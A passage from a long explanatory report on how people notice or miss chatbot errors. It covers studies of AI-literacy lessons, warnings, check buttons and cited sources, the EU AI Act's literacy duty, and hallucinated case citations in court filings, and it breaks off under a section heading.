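Many of the patients also limited that risk by using chatbots to prepare questions for their doctor, and said they would follow the doctor if the two disagreed. They then don't need to spot the chatbot's errors themselves, because the doctor can. This works for a long-term illness with regular appointments, but it wouldn't have protected the student with the headache, whom the chatbot had told to stay at home.

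### Whether newer models change the result

OpenAI told The Star that it had retired the model used in the Oxford trial, and that its newer models make far fewer mistakes on health questions and are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. The increase in follow-up questions is probably the most relevant change, because the models in the trial already named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when they had the full description. More medical knowledge could raise that score by at most five percentage points.

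The models had more room to improve at judging urgency, but progress there seems slow. Bionity's *ChatGPT advises going to the doctor too often for harmless complaints* describes a test of 22 versions of ChatGPT on 45 real cases. The best version got 74% right, and accuracy had improved only slightly since GPT-4.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* reports that a separate evaluation of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's medical service, found the opposite and more dangerous error: the service advised people to seek care within a day or two in more than half of the cases that needed an emergency department. The test itself may have caused some of these errors. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), which examined models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, argues that exam-style instructions account for some of the failures in tests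 of this kind.

All these tests used prepared cases or messages, so they can't show whether people have become better at using the answers. One of the Oxford trial's researchers writes in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain. The ChatGPT Health evaluation gives one reason to believe this. When a message mentioned that family or friends had played down the symptoms, the advice in borderline cases shifted, mostly toward less urgent care.

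## Two school lessons on how chatbots go wrong

People in the Oxford study and the film and puzzle experiments received no teaching about chatbots before they were tested. They might have done better after a lesson. Teams in Estonia and France each tried a short school lesson on how chatbots work and why they make mistakes, then tested what students did with a chatbot's help.

### Four minutes of reading in Estonia

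In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) tested 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. They picked 19 at random to read a text about ChatGPT and gave the other 17 only its introduction, which listed things ChatGPT does well.

The full text also explained that ChatGPT predicts the next word from patterns in its training text. It included advice on writing prompts (the requests a user types in) and screenshots of mistakes, such as ChatGPT describing the statesman Jaan Tõnisson as an Olympic wrestler. Students also read that ChatGPT sounds fluent and convincing even when it is wrong, and that it can explain quantum physics well but then fail a simple logic puzzle.

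Each student then did eight math puzzles meant for seventh and eighth graders. A screenshot below each puzzle showed GPT-4o's worked solution, which was right for four puzzles and wrong for four. Students could use GPT-4o's answer or choose from four others.

| | Introduction only | Full text |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Right advice rejected | 19.1% | 36.8% |
| AUC | 0.63 | 0.57 |
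| Good decisions out of 8 | 5.0 | 4.6 |

The last two rows follow from the first two. Across both groups, students accepted 52.1% of the wrong advice. Students who read the full text accepted slightly less of it than the other group, but the difference was not statistically significant. They also rejected almost twice as much of the right advice, a statistically significant difference.

Some of the errors were easy to spot by reading the solution. In one puzzle about weighing objects, ChatGPT calculated that an object weighed −200 grams, and 19 of the 36 students accepted its answer. In another, it gave a girl an age that wasn't among the four ages listed in the puzzle, and 21 accepted that.

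But students who rejected wrong advice weren't necessarily good at the puzzles. They then chose the right answer only 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among the four options. Some had probably rejected ChatGPT's answer just because they disliked how it looked.

Puppart and Aru find it hard to explain why the text made students reject more right advice. They doubt that it caused a general aversion to ChatGPT, because students should then have rejected more wrong advice as well. But the sample is too small to rule this out. Given how widely the students' scores varied, the text's true effect on wrong advice accepted could be anything from a fall of about 27 points to a rise of about 13. A fall of 18 points, which would match the drop for right advice, is well within that range.

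The design may also have made some careful students look too distrustful. Once a student rejected ChatGPT's answer, it disappeared from the options. A student who clicked "no" to try the puzzle alone and then reached the same correct answer could not have chosen it, and would have counted as rejecting good advice.

The lesson didn't make students take longer to decide. Students who took longer accepted less of the wrong advice, which Puppart and Aru see as a sign that over-reliance comes from fast thinking. But these students also rejected more of the right advice, so they may have been more inclined to reject advice in general.

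The text's practical tips were also of little use in this test. The text recommended asking ChatGPT the same question several times, asking for its reasoning, and checking facts elsewhere. Students looking at a screenshot couldn't ask again, the screenshot already showed the reasoning, and a logic puzzle contains no facts to look up.

Afterwards, readers of the full text felt better informed than the others about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly better informed about its limitations. Puppart and Aru suggest that these readers may already have known about the limitations. This fits the opinion polls, in which most people doubt AI's answers. If they did know, a lesson that mainly tells students that chatbots make mistakes repeats what they know without showing them how to find the mistakes.

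This small study doesn't rule out that reading can help. Puppart and Aru cite an earlier experiment in which a five-minute text about AI reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance, though it was not about chatbots like ChatGPT.

### Two hours of practice in France

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave a two-hour workshop to pupils aged about 13 to 15 at one French middle school. Like the Estonian text, it covered how language models produce text, why they make mistakes and why fluent answers need scrutiny, but the pupils also practiced. As a class, they first discussed common faults in chatbot answers. Then each small group received a goal and a prompt and predicted whether the prompt would produce a satisfactory answer. They tried it, judged the answer, and changed the prompt or asked a follow-up question if necessary.

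Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who hadn't attended the workshop did six science exercises with a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini. Each exercise came with a suggested prompt. Three of the prompts contained the details the chatbot needed, and the other three left out important ones, so the chatbot was likely to give a generic or incomplete answer. The pupils didn't know this. They could use the suggested prompt or write their own. They then judged the chatbot's answer, could ask a follow-up question, and wrote a final answer in their own words.

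| | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Complete prompts accepted | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Vague prompts accepted | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Follow-up asked after accepting a vague prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% |
| Average final score out of 20 | 10.3 | 11.4 |

The workshop pupils were also better at judging the chatbot's answers. Both groups were more likely to call an answer correct when it came from a complete prompt than from a vague one, but the odds ratio for this difference was about 2.5 times as large for the workshop pupils. For example, if each group called half of the answers to vague prompts correct, then on the most natural reading of the figures, pupils without the workshop would call about 67% of the answers to complete prompts correct, and workshop pupils about 84%.

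To protect the pupils' privacy, the researchers didn't collect their conversations, so they couldn't compare a pupil's judgment with the answer the pupil saw. Instead they inferred the answer's quality from the prompt, having checked separately that vague prompts led to poor answers and complete prompts to good ones.

The follow-up figures are the most striking, but they cover only vague prompts. Pupils who had learned to ask a follow-up every time would also score well on this measure. To rule this out, we would need to know how often pupils asked follow-ups after good answers.

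Other results suggest that the workshop pupils had learned more than a habit of asking questions. Among those who accepted vague prompts, pupils who asked more follow-ups wrote better final answers. There was no such link among pupils who hadn't taken the workshop. Those pupils also did worse when they replaced a complete prompt with their own, apparently because they left out something the chatbot needed. Workshop pupils who replaced a complete prompt didn't lose marks.

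The gain in final scores was only about one point out of 20, and both groups did poorly considering they had a chatbot to help them. The exercises didn't count toward the pupils' grades, so some may not have tried very hard.

The workshop also may not have caused all of these differences. The researchers assigned whole classes according to the school timetable. The 40 pupils without the workshop were 24 eighth graders and 16 ninth graders, so they may have come from as few as two classes. One good science teacher could account for part of the gap, and the researchers had no measure of the pupils' ability in science.

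Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. To be included, workshop pupils had to turn up on two days near the end of the school year, while the others had to turn up on only one. The workshop group may therefore have included more of the diligent pupils. A test after two days also can't show whether the pupils still asked follow-ups a month later.

### Which lesson taught discrimination

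The Estonian text did not teach students to tell right answers from wrong ones. Compared with students who read only the introduction, its readers rejected about 18 more right answers in every 100 and only 7 more wrong ones. They appear to have done worse than Reader B, who rejects right and wrong answers at the same rate, but the difference may be largely due to chance.

The French pupils moved some way toward Reader C, who rejects mostly wrong answers. They rejected 15 more of every 100 vague prompts but only 5 more of every 100 complete ones, which raises the AUC for prompts from 0.56 to 0.61. This improvement could be due to chance, since Clerc and colleagues found no significant difference in the pupils' ability to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. There is stronger evidence that the pupils judged answers better.

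However, the French pupils were looking for a different kind of fault. When a prompt leaves out an important detail, the answer tends to be generic or to miss part of the question, and a pupil can notice this by comparing the answer with the exercise sheet. A wrong closing time for a museum is specific and answers the whole question, so nothing in the workshop would help a pupil spot it. The researchers deliberately left out checking facts against other sources.

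Checking whether a chatbot has all the necessary information is still a valuable skill. In the Oxford trial, the participant who didn't say that his headache had started suddenly got advice based on an incomplete description. Someone used to checking might have added a detail or asked what other information to include. The participant would still have had to guess which details mattered, which is harder in medicine than in a school exercise with the facts printed on a sheet.

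### Reading, practice and what the tests measured

Practice is the most appealing explanation for the difference between the two results. In France, pupils predicted how well a prompt would work and then saw the chatbot's response, so they could find out when they were wrong. The Estonian students read about mistakes that someone else had found. Feedback also seems to have helped in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, but that experiment combined it with payment.

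But the French lesson was also far longer, at two hours. The Estonian students spent an average of 4.3 minutes on the full text, and Puppart and Aru had to exclude five who spent less than 30 seconds on it. The French lesson might therefore have worked better because of its length rather than because the students practised.

The tests differed at least as much as the lessons. The Estonian students had to decide, without the chatbot's help, whether a finished solution to a difficult puzzle was right. The French pupils could rewrite the prompt or ask another question, which they had practiced on other subjects. A fair comparison would give both lessons to students of the same age and test everyone on both tasks. Without that comparison, the two studies are weak evidence that practice works better than reading, and somewhat stronger evidence that a lesson should match what students will have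 to do.

### People who think they are good with AI

Schools and employers may not be able to find out who needs a lesson by asking people how much they know about AI. *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, an article from the Helsinki Institute for Information Technology, describes two experiments on how well people judge their own performance when they use ChatGPT. Researchers led by Aalto University in Finland had about 500 people answer logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test, half of them with AI, and estimate how well they had done. The researchers promised extra money for accurate estimates.

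People did better with ChatGPT, but they overestimated how well they had done. Those who considered themselves more AI-literate were more overconfident. People who perform badly at a task usually overestimate themselves most, but this pattern disappeared when participants used AI. Most participants rarely sent more than one prompt per question, and often pasted the question in and accepted the answer.

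Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggests that AI literacy may be too technical to help people use AI well. Someone may know what a token is and still be unable to tell whether ChatGPT has reasoned correctly about a law school question. But people who overrate their knowledge of AI will probably overrate their test scores too, which could produce the same result even if knowledge of AI did no harm. The experiments therefore don't show that teaching people about AI makes them overconfident.

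Puppart and Aru, however, cite a study in which clinicians who were not at all familiar with machine learning were seven times as likely to choose the treatment an AI recommended as those who were extremely familiar with it. In the French study, pupils' answers to questionnaires about AI and about their awareness of their own thinking had almost no relation to their final scores. Schools would therefore do better to watch students use a chatbot than to ask them how well they understand it.

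### Learning from errors people have met

Most adults will never attend a workshop, but many run into a chatbot's mistakes. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) used a written survey to ask 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, how such experiences had affected them. Participants answered largely in their own words, and 187 of them used language models.

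Of these users, 68% said they had come across hallucinations. Trust was unchanged for 49%, while 20% trusted language models slightly less and 31% much less. Some of those who trusted them much less hadn't known about hallucinations and seem to have lost trust while filling in the survey, after seeing an example. One wrote, "Damn, now I have even less trust."

Few people described giving up on chatbots. More often, people said they checked answers when a mistake would matter, such as in university coursework, but not for everyday questions. 38% said they always check, 51% said they check selectively, and 11% said they never do. Ryser and colleagues note that some of these accounts were inconsistent. For example, people who said they always checked also admitted relying on a chatbot's summaries without checking them.

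Ryser and colleagues see the participants' answers as a sign that people adjust their trust sensibly. They are partly right, since it makes sense to spend more time checking when a mistake would do more harm. But one participant wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", and put his trust at 70 to 80% when the answer had to be correct. An answer is no more likely to be right when less depends on it. His rule may help him decide when to check, but he can't use it to identify which answers are likely to be wrong.

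People can also only learn from the errors they notice. Among those who had encountered hallucinations, 58% mentioned poor content as the sign that helped them recognize one. Such errors are probably easier to catch. Someone who has caught ten absurd answers may conclude that she is good at spotting hallucinations, even if she has missed many plausible ones. One participant said he hadn't noticed any hallucinations but couldn't rule out that they had affected him.

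A teacher could deal with this by choosing the errors and revealing them afterwards. Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, argues that students need to be fooled by AI in a safe setting because telling them about hallucinations isn't enough. He bases this on inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in 1961. The theory is that a weak misleading argument prepares people to resist a stronger one, much as a vaccine prepares the body for a disease. The weak argument is supposed to show people that they are vulnerable and let them practice answering it.

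Research on misinformation supports the theory. In one large field experiment, people became better at recognizing manipulative content after watching 90-second YouTube videos about how manipulators use emotional language and false choices. Komissarov also says that students in his courses go from enthusiasm through frustration to more selective trust, but he describes these as informal observations and says that nobody has tested the theory on AI.

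The comparison with misinformation is imperfect because viewers can learn to spot emotional language and false choices in a message, but an invented fact may look the same as a real one. Being fooled by a chatbot might therefore teach a student to distrust everything it writes, unless the lesson also shows her how to find errors. Inoculation seems more promising for flattery, since a student can learn to notice when a chatbot has just agreed with whatever she said. For plain factual errors, being fooled could at least give her a reason to look things up, as fines have given lawyers who cited invented cases.

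### The EU's literacy duty

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act applies to companies that supply AI systems and to organizations that use them, but not to people who use AI privately. From February 2025, both had to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others using AI on their behalf (Data Protection Report, 2025). A school that uses AI would have to consider its teachers' AI literacy, but probably not its pupils', because pupils don't use AI on the school's behalf.

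The EU weakened this duty in a change that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including organisational requirement entered into force*. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), organizations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they don't have to guarantee any specific level of literacy for any individual. The law also requires the European Commission to publish practical examples of how to comply. The original proposal went further and would have replaced the duty with encouragement, according to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*.

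Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the law's definition of AI literacy, which covers the skills and knowledge needed to use AI in an informed way and an awareness of its opportunities and risks. The definition doesn't mention telling right answers from wrong ones. Reader B, who knows that chatbots make things up, would meet at least part of it.

An employer might now try to comply by giving staff a text like the Estonian one. Before the amendment, the European Commission warned in its guidance that merely asking staff to read a system's instructions "might be ineffective and insufficient". The Estonian result supports that warning, although reading a general text about ChatGPT for four minutes differs from reading the instructions for a tool one uses at work.

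National authorities have supervised the duty since August 2026. The AI Act itself sets no fine for breaching the duty (Cabral, 2025), but it lets member states make their own rules on penalties. National authorities could impose penalties, according to the Commission's updated guidance as quoted by the company blog 9am.

There seems to be no public evaluation of whether the duty has made anyone better at judging AI's answers. Parliament and the Council justified weakening it by citing the experience of the organizations affected and the burden on smaller companies, not any measurement of what staff had learned. Such measurements may be scarce because, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's summary of the Commission's guidance, employers don't have to test their employees' knowledge. The Commission has collected more than 40 examples of training and other initiatives, which data.europa.eu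 says it gathered through two surveys, but a list of what organizations offer doesn't show whether it works. An employer could test its training fairly cheaply by giving staff a mixture of right and wrong answers from the tool they use, before and after the training, and seeing which ones they accept.

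## Warnings, check buttons and cited sources

Developers can put a reminder on the screen, where it also reaches users who never get a lesson. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested several reminders on 477 American adults. They told participants that they were helping to test a new health assistant called Aida, but the researchers had scripted the conversation and put false claims into it, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

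A chatty version of Aida greeted participants, made small talk, brought up details from earlier in the conversation and displayed its answers letter by letter, as if someone were typing. The other version did none of this. The researchers also randomly assigned participants to four groups. One saw only a small cue. Two had a button that let them check whether evidence supported the answer; one of these groups could ignore the button, and the other had to click it before going on. The last group had neither a cue nor a button.

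People found the chatty version more credible, even when its claims were absurd. According to Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), a Russian news report on the experiment, the chatty style made Aida seem less cold and mechanical, which went along with more trust in its answers, but it did not make Aida seem more accurate or objective. In an earlier conference summary of the same experiment, Liao and Sundar instead attributed the effect to the feeling that somebody was there, so the reason for the effect seems less certain than the effect itself.

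Showing people a cue made almost no difference to their trust. McVerry describes the cue as an icon warning that the information might be incorrect, while Век describes it as a "check this information" button that didn't work. Trust fell only among people who clicked a working button. When clicking was optional, 61 of 122 people clicked.

### Whether the check caused the doubt

People who already distrust chatbots may be more likely to click a check button. If so, those who click would trust Aida less than those who don't, even if the check had no effect.

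Suppose people without a button rate their trust in Aida at 6 out of 10 on average. In the optional group, half the people click. If they rate their trust at 4 and the others rate theirs at 8, the group's average is still 6, so the button has only separated skeptics from believers. If those who don't click give a 6 instead, the average drops to 5, and checking has probably lowered trust. The required group gives a clearer test because both skeptics and believers have to click. Its average would stay at 6 if the button only sorted people in the optional group, and would fall if checking lowered trust.

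McVerry reports the fall in trust for everyone who clicked, without separating those who had to from those who chose to. But if the four groups were about the same size, some 119 people had to click, about two-thirds of everyone who did. Skeptics who chose to click therefore can't easily account for the fall. The check itself probably lowered trust, although a separate average for those required to click would be better evidence.

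Skeptics seem to check more when checking is optional. Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's answers, half of them wrong, and used a browser extension to record which other sites they visited. Whether people checked depended mainly on attitudes they already had, such as trust in chatbots. An optional check button therefore gives the least help to people who trust chatbots too readily, although they need it most.

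A required check reaches those people, but in the Penn State experiment it also showed participants that evidence didn't support the claim about ginger, so they didn't have to work out that it was false. Their doubt was a sensible response to a correction, as it was for the people in the conspiracy experiments who changed their minds after a second conversation. Users who decide to check a claim usually have to find the evidence themselves.

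Every claim tested was also false, so a button that made people suspicious of everything Aida wrote, as Reader B was, would have looked just as successful. A good check should also raise trust in correct answers, which the experiment could not test.

### General warnings

Many chatbots display the same warning with every answer. Such a warning can tell users how careful to be in general, but it contains no information about which answers are wrong:

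P(wrong | warning) = P(wrong)

A fixed warning is the same on every answer, so it can help people tell reliable answers from unreliable ones only if it makes them use knowledge they already have or look something up. A hedge written into the answer can vary with the model's uncertainty.

In a German experiment published in 2026, 508 adults read a chatbot's answers about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half of them saw a disclaimer saying the chatbot's data came from unknown sources and might be of poor quality. The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found the information. More than half the participants failed a check on whether they had taken in the message, but excluding them didn't change the result.

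This looks like a failure, but the sunscreen information was correct. A disclaimer that made people doubt it would have done harm.

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, tested a warning on both true and false answers with 419 Americans. Each participant rated 18 answers from GPT-3.5 from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). Six answers were true, six contained a subtle fabrication and six an obvious one. For example, when the question was what color the sun is when seen from space, the true answer was white, the subtle fabrication was pale violet, and the obvious one was neon green, with the false claim that space agencies were keeping this secret. With every answer, half the participants saw a warning that it might contain inaccurate information about people, places or facts.

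| Average accuracy rating | True answers | Subtle fabrications | Obvious fabrications |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 3.98 | 3.29 | 2.56 |
| Warning | 4.00 | 3.13 | 2.30 |
| Difference | +0.02 | −0.16 | −0.26 |

The warning lowered ratings of false answers but not of true ones, so it didn't make people respond like Reader B. The gap in ratings between true answers and subtle fabrications grew from 0.69 to 0.87 points. This fits the German result, where the warning also had little effect on how people viewed correct information.

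The improvement was small, though. Even with the warning, people rated the subtle fabrications slightly above the middle of the scale. They clicked "dislike" more often than people who hadn't seen the warning, but liked and shared answers about as often. The test conditions were also favorable, because two-thirds of the answers were false and participants had to judge the accuracy of each. Someone who knows a little about the sun also has a reason to doubt that it is violet, but she wouldn't have a similar reason to doubt an invented closing time for a museum.

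Blanchard and colleagues reviewed 18 studies of how people deal with AI errors and concluded that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the methods they examined. In one trial, medical students followed ChatGPT's diagnostic advice about as much whether or not they saw the warning that it can make mistakes. In another experiment, information about AI's weaknesses as a source reduced people's general trust in it, but particular false claims from AI influenced them just as much.

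A third experiment, by Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), gave 400 people a language model's help with law-school logic questions and with estimating numbers from pictures. It compared a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of words for which the model's uncertainty was high, and advice that only implied the answer. Blanchard and colleagues report that each reduced over-reliance in at least some versions of the task. But they generally didn't make people better at choosing when to rely on the model, and people in some groups became more confident after choosing badly.

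Warnings about particular weaknesses look more promising. In a 2023 study of three tasks, telling people where an AI system tended to fail helped them catch its errors and rely on it more appropriately. A chatbot could carry a warning that it is often wrong about the opening hours of small museums. A visitor would then know to phone the museum but could still trust the chatbot about the capital of Spain. But someone has to find out where the model fails and update the warning whenever the model changes.

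### Cited sources and visible inconsistencies

A link to a source makes an answer quicker to check, because the reader doesn't have to search for evidence. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested links, explanations and inconsistencies separately in a large experiment in which people answered factual questions with a language model's help. Blanchard and colleagues report that explanations made people rely more on the model whether it was right or wrong, but that people relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

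Explanations also made people rate the answers more highly and ask fewer follow-up questions. The Irvine team found something similar with long explanations. An explanation can make an answer feel complete without giving the reader anything new to check it against, whereas a link leads to a source outside the answer.

But links can also raise trust in answers that don't deserve it. According to the blog post *Just Checking* (2025), Li and Aral found that people trust AI-written text more when it has citations, even if the citations are wrong or invented. The two findings are compatible, because readers who open a link can discover that the page doesn't support the answer, while those who don't open it see only that the answer looks well researched. That appearance is a matter of style, like good grammar.

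How much links help therefore depends on how many people open them, and research on conversational search has found that few do. In a survey of 1,000 people, Warren and colleagues found that users considered sources crucial but worried about their reliability and the effort of checking them. In their experiment, sources and signals of confidence both changed people's first impression of an answer, but these effects disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct. A misleading source may therefore cause no lasting harm to someone who later learns the truth, but users often never learn it.

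An attentive reader can notice an inconsistency without clicking on anything, such as a closing time that doesn't fit the time of last admission. But a false answer may be consistent, and developers have little wish to leave contradictions in their products. They could instead show users the contradictions between several answers to the same question. A system called RELIC does something similar by comparing several long responses so that the user can see which claims recur. It would have exposed the three different birthdays that DeepSeek gave for Adam Kalai, but it would not expose a mistake that the model makes every time.

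### Finding the doubtful part of a long answer

A long answer may contain dozens of claims, and the reader has to decide which to check. In preparation for a tool called *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 daily users of language models to read machine-written biographies and accounts of historical events and scientific ideas. The readers highlighted whatever seemed doubtful and explained why.

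Readers were suspicious of very specific details, but also of vague passages. They noticed conflicts with what they already knew, and they tended to doubt whole paragraphs on subjects they knew nothing about. Some couldn't tell whether they were unsure. These clues are reasonable, but they can mislead. One reader asked why something "was first detected in 1968" when the text had mentioned earlier that people observed it in 1054. The dates suggest that the text was about the Crab Nebula. If so, both could be right, since astronomers saw the exploding star in 1054 and detected the pulsar it left behind in 1968.

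U-Lens lists the doubtful parts of an answer for inspection, in order of priority. For each part, it gives information to help the reader judge it and suggests a next step. Mei and colleagues compared it with a display that only marked the model's confidence. Eighteen people used both to check long answers before passing them on, with limited resources for checking. With U-Lens, they checked more efficiently, directed their effort better and found the work less demanding.

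The comparison is useful because both displays gave people information about the model's uncertainty. The benefit seems to have come from helping them decide what to do about it. The result is preliminary because the study had only 18 participants. They also knew their task was to check the answer, whereas someone planning a holiday or writing an email may never look at the list.

U-Lens also can't flag errors that a model makes with high confidence. A wrong date of this kind may appear near the bottom of the list or not at all, and the reader could reasonably take its absence as a sign that the date is safe to trust.

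### What over-reliance looks like on screen

Experimenters usually infer over-reliance from a person's final answer, which doesn't show how she reached it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead studied how 77 people worked as they used a language model to solve quizzes, summarize articles and plan trips. The researchers had put plausible false information into the model's answers. Blanchard and colleagues summarize how participants who relied heavily on the model differed from those who didn't.

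People who accepted little of the false information first read the task carefully, then searched the material closely for particular points. Those who accepted more of it tended to skip the careful reading, copy whole paragraphs and return to the model repeatedly. When they did look at the material, they located information only roughly. Some hesitated over a false claim but accepted it anyway.

The hesitation means that some people had noticed a problem, or at least felt unsure, and still didn't act, so telling them that chatbots make mistakes would add little. They may have needed a quick way to check the claim, or a reason to spend time on it.

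Software could interrupt users only when they paste a long paragraph seconds after it appears. This would bother careful users less than a check on every answer. But software that reacts to copying alone would also interrupt people who paste correct answers. It would work better if it also used the model's confidence. Users might also object to a chatbot's developer recording how they read and paste.

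### Chatbots that speak for an organization

Users have an additional reason to believe a chatbot offered by an airline, a hospital or an employer, because it seems to answer on the organization's behalf. Blanchard and colleagues reviewed research on how people detect errors in such systems and found few direct studies. Most of the evidence comes from related situations, such as searching for a product or answering a quiz with AI.

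They distinguish between being skeptical of an answer, checking it and relying on it. All 18 of the studies they list examine reliance, but only six examine checking and two examine skepticism. If people rely less on a chatbot after some change to the screen, we usually don't know whether they doubted it more, checked it more or just ignored it. None of the studies compared topics to see whether people examine some kinds of answer more closely than others. The later experiment by Warren and colleagues did include several topics, and people were skeptical of the medical answers whatever signal accompanied them, but this doesn't show that they knew which answers were wrong.

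A link to the correct information may do little to help people catch a chatbot's error. In one legal case, an Air Canada passenger had asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot wrongly indicated that he could apply for the reduction after his trip, though its answer included a link to a page with the correct rule. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions, and held the airline responsible for the information on its website.

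The passenger's trust was reasonable, since an airline ought to know its own rules. Unlike someone who asks a general chatbot about Madrid, he could also hold the airline responsible for the answer. That responsibility gives organizations a reason to improve their chatbots rather than warn about them, for example by having them draw answers from the organization's own documents. An airline has a limited number of rules, so its chatbot could show the exact paragraph beside the answer. The passenger could then have compared the two without opening another page.

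Organizations also have a reason to make their chatbots sound better than they are. Blanchard and colleagues point out that the company that posts a disclaimer also advertises the product, and that the advertising may remove the doubt the disclaimer was meant to create. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission finalized an order requiring DoNotPay to pay $193,000 for marketing its chatbot as equivalent to a human lawyer without evidence. Almost nobody has tested how far a familiar brand makes people check less.

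### What checking costs

Yazan and colleagues cite research in which 88% of statements in information-seeking conversations contained something worth checking. Nobody will check all of that, and checking finds fewer errors as models become more accurate. Suppose each check takes two minutes and always gives the correct answer. If a chatbot gets 80 of 100 answers right, checking them all takes 200 minutes and finds 20 errors, or one every 10 minutes. If it gets 98 right, the same 200 minutes of checking finds two errors, or one every 100 minutes.

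A signal that flags doubtful answers can greatly reduce the time needed to find errors. Suppose the chatbot that gets 80 of 100 answers right flags 35, including 15 of the 20 wrong ones. This corresponds to an AUC of 0.75, which current models can achieve. Checking only the flagged answers takes 70 minutes and finds 15 errors, or one every 4.7 minutes. Missing the other five errors would be unacceptable for doses of medicine, but for most purposes the time saved is worth it.

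Annoyance is harder to measure. In 2021 Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs that made people think before accepting an AI's suggestion about nutrition, for instance by having them make their own choice first. These designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Penn State's required check could have the same problem. People may tolerate one compulsory click in an experiment, but someone who had to click after every answer would probably soon do it without reading.

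Checking can also lead people to reject correct answers. In Yazan and colleagues' study, some participants checked everything because they wrongly assumed the questions were too hard for the chatbot. The researchers found under-reliance as well as over-reliance, and using a search engine wasn't associated with more accurate answers. They also cite earlier experiments on false news, in which searching for more information made people 18 to 22% more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true.

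People who consulted another AI system gave more accurate answers. This does not necessarily contradict Magnus, who thought that asking several chatbots was little better than asking one. The researchers had planted the errors in their own chatbot, so another chatbot was not especially likely to repeat them, whereas two ordinary chatbots may have learned the same mistake from similar text. The people who chose to consult a second chatbot may also have been more skilled to begin with.

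### What the main chatbots offer

As of late 2026, the main chatbots offer only some of the features researchers have tested. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all display a general reminder that they can be wrong. In January 2026, ChatGPT's reminder read, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Consider checking important information." All three can also search the web and link to the pages they used, and search engines now put AI-written summaries above their ordinary results, so users often see an answer and the means to check it on the same screen.

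Chatbots don't normally show how confident the model is in each claim, list the claims that most need checking, or require a check before the user continues. Blanchard and colleagues think that organizations are unlikely to highlight doubtful words in their chatbots' answers voluntarily, and that a general warning is easiest to add. A warning takes one line of text and doesn't slow anyone down, while a highlighted sentence draws attention to a weakness in the product.

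## Lawyers and engineers who sign off machine work

Nobody tells most chatbot users to check an answer, and most lose little by believing a wrong one. A lawyer who signs a court filing is responsible for its contents, which a chatbot can't be, and a judge can fine her if the cases she cites don't exist. Engineers who approve an AI system's work answer for it to their employers. If duty and punishment can teach people to catch errors in fluent text, lawyers and engineers should be among the first to learn.

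### Invented cases in court

In 2023, two New York lawyers used ChatGPT for research while fighting a motion to dismiss their client's injury claim against the airline Avianca. Their filing cited at least six court decisions that did not exist and quoted from them. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, when the court and the airline's lawyers asked about the decisions, the two lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined them and their firm $5,000 for failing to check the cases and for defending them afterwards. He also made the lawyers write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

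*Mata v. Avianca* became famous. The programmer Simon Willison wrote at the time that the story would spread and "hopefully inoculate a lot of lawyers and other professionals" against the same mistake. Willison (2025) later called that assumption naive in *AI Hallucination Cases*.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, began compiling court decisions about AI hallucinations in legal filings in April 2025. His database held 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025), and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

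The total can only grow, so the number of new cases per quarter shows the trend better. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. At that pace, the fourth quarter would end with about 200.

The real fall is probably smaller. These quarterly figures add up to 1,390, but the database grew by 1,622 over the same period, so Charlotin seems to have added more than 200 older cases. He will probably find more from recent months too. In Britain, the count was still rising in the autumn, from 76 confirmed or suspected cases by 3 September in the barrister Matthew Lee's *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (2026) to 100 eight weeks later in his *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026).

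### Fines, courses and a correction that corrected nothing

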